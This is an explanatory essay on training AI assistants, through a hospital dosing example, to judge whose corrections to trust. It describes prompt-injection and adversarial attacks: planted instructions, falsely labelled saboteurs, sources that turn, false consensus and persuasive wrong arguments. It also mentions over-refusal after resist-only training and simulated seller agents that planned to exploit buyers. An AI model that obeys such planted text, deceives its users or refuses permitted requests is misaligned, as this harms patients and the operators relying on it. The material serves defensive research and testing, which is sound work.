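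$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_0$ is the set of all possible replies, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of replies that obey the $i$-th role, counting from the top. If the hospital's developer message requires French and the user asks for under 100 words, French replies under 100 words satisfy both. If the user demands English instead, no reply satisfies both, and the model ignores the user's demand.

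Read literally, this rule would require the model to obey an instruction on a web page to email a patient's record to a stranger if no higher-ranking message mentioned email, because the instruction would conflict with nothing. The *Model Spec* prevents this by giving tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking message delegates some to them.

### Training models to respect the ranking

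Small models are very bad at following the main instruction over conflicting text in the prompt before they are trained to do so. In a language-detection task from *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 when given only the main instruction and 4.5 when other text in the prompt conflicted with it. DPO on examples of such conflicts raised the second score to 70.7. The same training raised Llama3.1-8B's score on conflicting prompts only from 0.6 to 15.2.

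Guo and colleagues got much better results with reinforcement learning on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. A second model, with its safety training removed, fills the gap with an attack. It tests the attack on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it based on the results until it runs out of attempts. A short program, rather than a model, then grades the reply. The attacks get harder during training because GPT-5-Mini gets better at resisting them.

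| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisted planted instructions, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted planted instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training set also contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message had declared not to be secret. Refusing these counted as failure. When the researchers left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Resist-only training produced the same over-correction in the persuasion studies, and the remedy there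 was also to include cases where the model should not resist.

There are other ways to set up the reward. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) has the model reason about how the system and user instructions relate before it answers, and trains on pairs that agree as well as pairs that conflict. *HIPO* (2026) uses two separate judges, one for compliance with the system prompt and one for usefulness to the user, and solves

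$$\max_\theta\; J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) > \tau,$$

where each $J$ is an average score and $\tau$ is the lowest compliance the developer will accept. A developer could borrow this form for deference by maximising the warranted acceptance rate while keeping the unwarranted rate below a limit. She could take the limit from the break-even rule, which would make her choice of trade-off explicit instead of leaving it to the mix of training examples.

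Ranking four roles is also much easier than ranking everyone in a hospital, including consultants, ward pharmacists, agency nurses and software agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between instructions of many different ranks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on some tests with only two ranks. Human checks of the many-rank benchmark suggest that at least 80% is attainable.

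### Whose claims to believe

All of this training teaches models which instructions to obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply. Under the *Model Spec*, the model should treat an instruction inside a tool result as information, but this rule doesn't determine how much the model should believe that information.

A blood result can still be trustworthy when an attacker has planted an instruction next to it telling the assistant to email the patient's record. The assistant can fail by obeying the instruction or by rejecting both the instruction and the blood result. A test that only checks whether the assistant sent the email will miss the second failure, so the grader should also check whether the dose reflects the blood result.

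Claims and instructions aren't always easy to separate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model to sort spam, and a commenter advertising a cryptocurrency assures any language model reading the comment that it is definitely not spam. OpenAI classifies this as a malicious instruction, but grammatically it is a claim. The model should disregard it because the commenter has an obvious motive to lie, which is a reason not to believe the claim.

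Published guidance covers some of these judgements. OpenAI tells its models to consider how much control the user has over a source, so an instruction file in the user's own project deserves more trust than a stray file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. That passage is mostly about which instructions to follow. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should also treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, and trust an established programming tool more than a low-quality website. This guidance is sensible, but the assistant can't use it to check whether someone who claims to be a pharmacist is one.

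Shapira and colleagues found that models too readily believe a user who reports a tool's answer. Roles could still reduce this weakness, because the user's report and a real tool result arrive in different roles. A developer can put the same blood test result in each role and reward the model for trusting the tool's copy more.

### Getting a credential to the model

The simplest credential is a statement from the operator, in this case the hospital that runs the assistant. When the pharmacist logs in, the hospital's software adds a line to the developer message such as "This user signed in at 08:10 with a staff card and PIN, and is a ward pharmacist." Developers can do this today. The line should include how the software checked the user's identity, because a password is weaker evidence than a card and PIN.

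The software must also keep text written by the user out of that channel. If it copies display names from user profiles, an impostor can change his name to "J. Smith, verified pharmacist" and the claim will appear to come from the hospital.

For messages from other models, the equivalent is a signed identity. The sending agent uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the hospital's software checks it with a matching public key. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. The software should do the checking and give the language model only the result, since the model is bad at this kind of arithmetic and an attacker could persuade it to report a different result. Digital signatures are routine in other software, but none of the training studies described so far taught a model to use them when deciding whether to defer. A signature also covers only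 the last step, from the sending agent to the hospital, so if an honest agent repeats a claim from a poisoned web page, its message will still carry a valid signature.

A protected reliability record, also a proposal, would go further. The hospital would count each sender's right and wrong corrections in a database that only laboratory results and staff checks can update. Its software would put the current counts in the developer message. The protection matters because some agents write their own notes about whom to trust, and an attacker who can influence the conversation may be able to influence those notes.

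The model then has to learn to use the channel. A developer could write pairs of training examples that share a clinical message and the sentence "the sender is a verified pharmacist", but put that sentence in the developer message in one example and in the user's message in the other. The sentence is evidence only when it appears in the developer message. She could also have an attacking model write the user's side during training, as Guo and colleagues did. Their trained model became more robust to messages containing a fake system message, an attack held out from training, which is encouraging. But they graded whether the model obeyed the fake message, and nobody has shown that this robustness carries over to factual claims.

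She would also need the opposite kind of example, in which a verified pharmacist sends a surprising correction that is right. Without it, the model could do well by distrusting everyone who mentions a credential.

### When somebody steals the pharmacist's account

A credential identifies an account but doesn't show who is using it, so a thief who has the pharmacist's card and PIN will pass every check and inherit her good record. The thief can do more damage the better the developer has trained the assistant to defer.

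The hospital can reduce the damage by narrowing what each credential covers. The pharmacist's could apply only to doses, only for patients on her ward and only until her shift ends. For a few dangerous actions, the software can require a second pharmacist's approval, whatever the assistant concludes. If thieves control 1% of accounts at random, the chance that both approvals are fraudulent is about 0.01%, though one phishing email may well catch several colleagues, which would make the chance higher.

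The assistant can also notice that a request looks wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has edited them to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrator access. The model should stop, explain what looks suspicious and ask the user to confirm.

That works because the user and the wiki are separate sources. If the thief is using the pharmacist's account, asking that account to confirm achieves nothing, because the thief will say yes. The assistant should ask somebody else, or the software should call the ward. These checks will delay some real pharmacists with unusual requests, so they make sense only where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

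Once the hospital discovers the theft, it should cancel the login and remove the thief's messages from the record. If the software stored which device sent each correction, the pharmacist can keep the reputation she earned before then.

### Routing and voting

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and have the surrounding software decide whose answer to use. The simplest version is a router, which sends each question to the model predicted to answer it best. ChatGPT has used one. OpenAI describes a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to models that handle them better.

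Routing tolerates any number of faulty models, as long as it doesn't choose one of them. It suits cases where one model is clearly strongest, and it is supported by Kaushal and Singh's finding that selecting one response usually beat deliberation. But it loses any information that only the other models have. For example, if only the ward's own agent has last night's kidney result, a stronger model will answer the dosing question without it.

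*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a small model on questions from seven benchmarks, and compared taking the most common of all their first answers with letting the copies debate before voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, immediate voting averaged 76.9% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single copy 72.1%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

They conclude that voting provides most of the benefit usually credited to debate. The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the averages suggest, because voting's whole advantage comes from an arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and two-round debate 73.4%. Even so, voting is preferable when the scores are tied, because it takes much less computation.

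In their explanation, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. It picks an answer with probability proportional to its tally, then adds one for each answer it hears, including its own. Suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, and it hears five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average it adds 3 and 2, giving 9 and 6, so its belief in the right answer is still 60%. Debate changes individual agents' beliefs but doesn't improve them on average.

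This result requires that an agent's neighbours be, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is, which rules out an expert. If the example includes an expert, that agent might start with tallies of 9.5 and 0.5 while the other four start with 6 and 4. After one round, the expert's expected belief in the right answer falls from 95% to 86%, the others' rises from 60% to 62%, and the group average stays at 67%. Choi and colleagues prove a more general version of their theorem for unequal agents, in which a measure of the group's collective belief stays constant in expectation. Agents who count every answer equally will therefore dilute an expert's judgment, much as the teams in Pappu and colleagues' ranking tasks did.

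A vote has the same problem. Suppose five agents vote on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 80% of the time. A vote is also fairly easy to attack. If all five agents are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. That falls to 82% if one of them always votes for the wrong answer, and to 51% if two do.

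Choi and colleagues also tried to improve debate. When agents kept any right answer they reached, the average after five rounds was 82.9%, but this requires the answer key. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the majority, raised the average from about 71% to 75.2%, still below a plain vote. This rule would be bad for a team with an expert, because an expert who alone has the right answer would be the only member who still has to reconsider.

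Giving the five copies different personas helped on a medical exam, where debate scored up to 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. On school mathematics, voting still scored higher, with 93.7% against 89.0% for debate. The personas were only instructions to the same model, so the "doctor" had no knowledge that the "programmer" lacked.

Weighted voting can in principle protect an expert. When questions are yes-or-no and sources make mistakes independently, the best weight for a source with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for the expert and 0.41 for each of the others. It would take eight of them to outvote her. But $p$ is hard to find out. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by the agents' stated confidence did slightly better than plain voting, but only after the researchers corrected for how well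 that confidence matched accuracy. An attacker can claim to be certain, so the weights should come from a protected record.

### Asking a separate verifier

A verifier is a second model that reads an answer and accepts or rejects it. It can cope with many faulty agents as long as it isn't faulty itself and can recognise a right answer. Guo and colleagues tested one as an extra defence for their trained model. Paid attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with the verifier and 11.7% without it. Several other add-ons, such as repeating the high-ranking instruction at the end, improved the original GPT-5-Mini but gave the trained version little extra robustness relative to the ability it lost, and some made it less robust.

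Their verifier was a copy of the model it checked. That is a reasonable way to catch broken rules, but it would be a poor way to judge the pharmacist's correction. If the standard dose looks right to the assistant, it will probably look right to the copy too, which will then reject her correction. A verifier that can open the laboratory database would accept it. Above all, the verifier needs access to evidence the assistant lacks.

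### Filtering messages between agents

Since the 1980s, engineers have studied the related problem of how computers can agree when some of them are Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including lying. In a network where every member can talk to every other, a standard condition for agreement with $B$ Byzantine members is a total of $N \ge 3B+1$ members, so tolerating one requires a group of at least four. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that language models can fail to agree even when the group meets this condition. Adding a classical filter to the agents restored agreement in fully connected groups.

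A typical filter of this kind drops the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers and averages the rest. Suppose three agents propose 1,000 mg and the pharmacist, who alone has seen the blood result, proposes 500 mg. If $B = 1$, the filter drops her number and one of the others, and the group agrees on 1,000 mg. It would also have dropped the 500 mg if a saboteur had proposed it. Agreement is useful for keeping databases consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the dose is right.

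Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, a paper at ICML 2026, adapt the idea to written answers. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent answers the question, scores its own answer from 0 to 1, and then repeats four steps:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself and ignores any confidence the neighbour claims.
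3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number $F$.
4. It writes a new answer after reading the ones that remain, with their scores.

SAC assumes that no agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours, counting honest but weak models as well as attackers. The network also needs enough connections that discarding $F$ messages per agent can't split it into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent assigns these scores itself, so the proof offers little protection if the agent judges answers poorly.

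The tests used teams of seven with $F$ set to 3. Most teams had four strong models, two weak ones and an attacker that sent a weak model's answers and claimed 100% confidence in them. In the HMMT-25 test, the team had four strong models and three attackers. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, relies on agents' reported confidence. These are the results when every agent could see every other agent.

| Test and strong model | Strong agents before SAC | Strong agents after SAC | Honest majority, SAC | Honest majority, CP-WBFT |
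|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 78% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| Commonsense, GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 67% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

SAC clearly outperforms CP-WBFT, whose performance collapses because it relies on the attacker's claim to be certain. This result is the best evidence among these studies that a system shouldn't rely on an agent's own claims about its reliability.

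It is less clear that SAC beats a plain vote without discussion. On HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, all four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem before exchanging any messages. Four is a majority of the seven agents, so a plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, the score was 93.3%. SAC also needs $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, which is 91 here, compared with seven for the vote. The strong agents in the table improved only on MATH-500.

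The attack was also a weak test of SAC. SAC never reads the attacker's false confidence, so it only had to filter out a weak model's wrong answers. Lee and colleagues didn't try an attacker who writes answers designed to score well with the other agents, and they list this narrow range of attacks as a limitation. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider difficulty with borrowing such methods. The classical theory often assumes well-defined failures, while a language model can fail in ways that depend on meaning and chance.

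The third step can cause the assistant to ignore real experts. Suppose it scores its own standard dose at 0.9 and the pharmacist's half dose at 0.2. Even with $F$ at 1, it may discard her answer before considering it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can persist in an error because it scores correct neighbours too low. Like the model trained by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, SAC can mistake a correct but implausible answer for an attack.

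### When to train the model and when to leave it alone

Voting and filtering also depend on provenance, because they assume a limit on how many agents an attacker controls. If anyone can join the group, an attacker can register enough agents to outvote everyone else. A figure such as $F$ is therefore meaningful only if the operator controls who joins.

With that in place, the system is the better choice when several sources answer the same question independently, their answers are easy to compare, and none of them has a decisive fact that the others lack. For example, three models can each read a number off a scanned form, and the software can take the majority answer and send disagreements to a person. Training any of the models to defer would add cost and create a new way to attack them.

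Only a trained model can handle cases where the decisive fact arrives in a single message and its value depends on the rest of the conversation. A vote among copies of the assistant can't reveal that the patient's kidneys failed overnight. The model has to read the pharmacist's message, notice that it quotes a blood result, check who sent it and decide whether to look the result up. Software can enforce a few fixed rules around that decision, such as requiring a second signature above a maximum dose, but nobody can list in advance every correction a pharmacist might reasonably make.

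## Attacking the trained model and deciding whether it passes

Training an assistant to defer gives attackers a new way to manipulate it. If it defers to people with a certain job title or a good record, attackers can fake the title or build up the record. Before releasing the model, the developer should attack each cue the model may have learned to rely on. Five kinds of attack cover most of the cues that the training methods described so far could teach.

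### A saboteur with the expert's label

A model trained with named experts may learn to follow whoever has an expert's name. A tester can check for this by giving that name to a saboteur. If the model has learned this shortcut, the name will raise its acceptance of wrong answers about as much as its acceptance of right ones.

Pappu and colleagues gave their saboteur no label. The closest published test is TrustFork, a benchmark that Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. One model, the orchestrator, assigns parts of a job to four others, one of which has a harmful goal. The orchestrator sees a description of each model, such as its name or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own family. The researchers can falsify a description without changing the model it describes.

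The orchestrator acted on the harmful advice in 72.0% of cases where another member contradicted it, averaged over 16 systems. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. Even when it had to consult all four members, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The 72.0% figure covers a small part of the data. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs out of 27,826 in which the harmful member kept its authority after a contradiction, so some systems' rates, such as Kimi-K2.6's 100%, may come from very few cases. In addition, the labels described model families and tiers, which are only loosely related to expertise.

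The final outcome can hide this failure. Kimi-K3 had the lowest harm score of any system, yet it kept following the harmful member in 92.0% of contradicted cases. A tester therefore has to record whose advice the model followed as well as how the job ended.

Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried. But for the hospital assistant, this would also hide the pharmacist's login, which would lower both acceptance rates.

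### A source that earns trust first

Training on track records can teach a model to follow anyone who has been right so far, and an attacker can exploit this by being helpful until the answer matters. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a website that first gave correct help then misled coding agents in an average of 71.4% of 56 simulated workplaces. They also found that the earlier help made the attack more successful. They allowed up to two attempts in each workplace and counted the attack as successful if either worked. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 47%.

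*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 models on the party game Werewolf and described a similar weakness as "uncritical credulity toward trusted speakers".

A reliable source may also start to mislead without anyone planning an attack. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which buyers could judge sellers only by reputation. When the researchers probed the models playing the sellers, every one planned to exploit buyers near the end, without being told to. The probes measured plans rather than sales, but they show why a long good record can be misleading when the source will soon have nothing to lose.

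If a source gives 20 right answers and then a harmful wrong one, a model that always follows it is still 95% accurate, so average accuracy can easily hide this attack. The tester should score the last answer separately and vary how many right answers come before it. It's reasonable for the model to accept the source's answers somewhat more often after a run of right ones, but it shouldn't stop checking them when a mistake would do serious harm.

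### Several sources agreeing falsely

Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources reached their answers separately. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that one attacker controls all three and makes them agree on a wrong answer, their accuracy when they agree falls to about 71%, barely better than that of one honest adviser. A model that has only learned to count how many advisers agree won't account for this risk.

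Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one deciding model the opinions of five peers and told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the six models held up against one or two attackers, but their accuracy fell sharply once three attackers formed a majority. When all five peers argued for the wrong answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A model that decided by counting how many peers backed each answer would show the same sharp drop.

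In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four assistants recommend the same wrong treatment to a model playing a doctor. The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of 50 clinical questions, but on none once a verifier checked the prescription against guidelines.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 100% comes from a doctor programmed to accept any consensus of more than three assistants, so the result was certain in advance. A doctor left to reason independently failed 98% of the time, but some of those failures were probably ordinary dosing errors. Any departure from the guideline counted as a successful attack, even a small difference in dose, and the results table doesn't include a doctor without attackers. In earlier runs on single questions, the independent doctor also failed with only two attackers, while the doctor told to respect the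 majority didn't.

The verifier's perfect score has a similar problem, because the answer key came from the same guidelines the verifier used. The verifier would also block the real pharmacist's half dose, and Bashir and colleagues didn't test any case where departing from the guideline was right.

### A persuasive wrong argument

A model trained to accept good reasons may instead learn to accept well-written arguments, even when their reasons are bad. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three models debated exam questions, with one of them arguing for a wrong answer. The paper reports that this adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

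Part of that loss occurs even if no model changes its answer. If three models vote and each is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Replacing one with a model that always votes for a wrong answer, and matches any wrong answer from the other two, lowers that to 49%. The drop would be smaller if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

The change in accuracy from the first round to the last is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary has the same vote in every round. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 30 percentage points for four older models. For GPT-4o, the change ranged from a 6-point fall to a 9-point rise, depending on the test.

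A more skilled attacker did better against GPT-4o. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 2.6 points during the original attack, but fell by 5.0 points when the adversary wrote several arguments each time and sent the one that a preference model rated highest. Ko and colleagues found that a single attacker generally did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. Appeals to credibility or logic also swayed Qwen2.5-14B on academic questions, but had little extra effect on the 7B version.

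Reasoning may help both the attacker and the model under attack. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models resist persuasion better, but also persuade others far more when they share their thinking. A stubborn model can also be persuasive. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 revised only 1.3% of its own verdicts and was among the least accurate of the three models, but another model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

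The tester can detect this shortcut by making the argument longer or more polished while keeping the wrong answer and the facts behind it the same. The model shouldn't accept the answer more often, since the evidence hasn't changed.

### A real expert outside their field

The last attack uses an honest expert. Suppose the ward pharmacist, correctly logged in, misreads a patient's heart trace and tells the assistant it is normal. A model that has learned to defer to experts on every subject, rather than only in their own field, will accept her reading as readily as it accepts her advice on doses.

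Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Pappu and colleagues' benchmark results, in which the best team member to follow changed from question to question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a team that always followed its best single model would miss about 39% of the questions that at least one member answered correctly, although some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

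A developer could have the same verified pharmacist make right and wrong claims about both doses and heart traces. If the model accepts her claims about heart traces as often as her claims about doses, it is ignoring her field. But it shouldn't reject everything she says about hearts. If she points to a cardiologist's report in the patient's file, the model should read the report and believe it.

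### Why one saboteur did so little damage

These results seem to contradict Pappu and colleagues' finding that consensus protects a team from a saboteur. The attackers faced quite different tasks, however.

| Study | Attackers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pappu and colleagues | One per team, no label | A worse overall ranking | Little damage |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | One of three debaters | A wrong answer by majority vote | Large losses in older models, little in GPT-4o |
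| Ko and colleagues | Up to five of five peers | A wrong answer from one deciding model | Collapse from three attackers upwards |
| Bashir and colleagues | Four of four assistants | Any departure from the guideline | 98% to 100% success |
| Mao and colleagues | One of four, sometimes with a false label | The orchestrator acts on contradicted advice | 72.0% on average |

The number of honest agents explains some of the difference. One attacker among five peers did little damage in Ko and colleagues' study, as did one saboteur in the ranking teams. But Amayuelas and colleagues found that adding honest agents didn't stop their adversary, so a larger majority isn't enough when its members are easy to persuade. Their adversary also had an easier task, because it only had to persuade the others of one wrong answer, while the saboteur had to spoil a 15-item ranking.

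With three runs per condition, the saboteur experiment may also have been too small to detect a serious loss. If those runs varied as much as the runs with an expert on the moon task, a comparison for one type of team would have a 95% margin of about 14 points of error. That is more than the loss of about 10 points that teams suffered by failing to follow their expert.

No study has separately varied the number of attackers and their task, skill and label, so it would be too strong to credit compromise with all the protection. The evidence still fits the view that teams can withstand a lone attacker with no label and a crude aim. Training a team to defer removes some of that protection whenever the label is wrong.

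### How to run the test

The four-cell test described earlier measures acceptance with a fixed set of messages. A test against attackers needs four additions.

1. **Hold out whole types of attack.** If the training data included false agreement and persuasive arguments, the developer should test on labelled saboteurs and sources that turn. New wording for a familiar attack is a much easier test. Where she can afford several training runs, she can leave out a different type each time.

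2. **Let the attacker adapt.** An attacking model should practise on the trained model, read its replies and revise its messages, and then face new cases that count towards the score. The number of attempts matters. If each message has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds at least once 64% of the time. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes a system for scoring how far agents can trust each other's messages, argues that attackers can't adapt in this way because they can't see the trust scores. But an attacker who sees only the final answers can still learn which messages work. Ko and colleagues used prompted attackers and acknowledge that specially trained ones might be stronger. Reinforcement learning can produce such attackers, as *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* showed for changing opinions. Kim and Cho, in *GOODLIAR*,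 used it to train an agent that writes deceptive text to change a model's beliefs about mathematical and philosophical truths.

3. **Run the expert and the impostor in identical teams.** Each question needs four versions, with an accurate member or a saboteur who is either named as the expert or not. Everything else should stay the same, including the other members and the announcement. The saboteur should push one plausible wrong answer. The useful comparison is how much the name raises acceptance of each. The cases also need some evidence that separates the two, such as a blood result the model can look up, because no training can distinguish identical messages.

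4. **Compare with the right baselines.** The attacker should adapt separately to the untrained model, or its attacks will suit only the trained one. The developer also needs results for the best single model working alone and for the team without an attacker. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate can lower accuracy with no attacker present, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Without that baseline, a tester could blame the saboteur for losses caused by the discussion.

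### A pass rule with numbers

The developer should fix the pass rule before she sees any results. For dose corrections, she might require a warranted acceptance rate of at least 85%, and an unwarranted acceptance rate of at most 10% under the worst attack. A test only estimates these rates, so the measured figures need to clear the limits by a margin. For a measured rate $p$ and $n$ independent cases, the 95% margin is about

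$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 300 cases and a rate near 90%, the margin of error is 3.4 points. To pass, the model has to accept at least 266 of 300 warranted corrections (88.7%) and at most 21 of 300 unwarranted ones (7%) under each attack. A more exact formula makes each limit two cases stricter.

Passing all five attacks is harder than passing one. A model whose true rate is 7% under every attack would pass all five only about 5% of the time, while a model at 4% would nearly always pass. If the developer thinks this is too strict for a model whose true rate meets the 10% ceiling, she should collect more cases instead of raising the ceiling. With 1,200 cases per attack, the margin halves.

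The table shows an invented candidate, with 300 cases behind each rate except the average.

| Measure | Untrained model | Candidate | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted acceptance | 64% | 91% | Yes |
| Unwarranted: saboteur labelled as expert | 30% | 51% | No |
| Unwarranted: source that turns | 28% | 6% | Yes |
| Unwarranted: false agreement | 34% | 7% | Yes |
| Unwarranted: persuasive argument | 36% | 6% | Yes |
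| Unwarranted: expert outside their field | 22% | 5% | Yes |
| Average unwarranted acceptance | 30% | 15% | Not part of the rule |

The candidate accepts far more good corrections than the untrained model and, on average, half as many bad ones. It still fails, because it follows a labelled saboteur about half the time. An attacker who discovers this will use the label every time and succeed 51% of the time, up from 36% with the best attack on the untrained model.

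Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed its answers on a hard academic exam after 85.3% of attempts to correct it and 51.1% of attempts to mislead it. The second rate is about five times the ceiling, even though it averages seven styles of persuasion instead of taking the worst one. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results don't show how current models would score.

### Who should set the thresholds

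The failed candidate might still do less harm than the untrained model. Suppose wrongly accepting a correction is ten times as harmful as wrongly refusing one, every honest correction is warranted, and attackers always use the best attack available. The candidate then causes less total harm if fewer than about 15% of corrections come from attackers, so a hospital that sees one impostor a year might reasonably choose to use it.

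A ceiling helps because the share of attackers will rise once they learn that a false label works, and they may also make more dangerous requests. It limits the damage even if the estimated number of attackers is badly wrong.

The hospital can judge the risks better than the developer can. Its pharmacists know how much harm a wrong dose does, and its security staff know how often people steal logins. The developer knows what the model can do, but she wants to release it, so she shouldn't choose the limits alone or change them after seeing the scores. Patients bear most of the harm from either mistake and usually have no say in which assistant the hospital buys. That is a good reason for a regulator to set minimum standards for the most dangerous actions, and for an outside tester to keep the held-out attacks secret.

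Pausing a drip and deleting records need different pairs of limits. If no available model meets the limits for an action, the hospital should require a person to approve that action.
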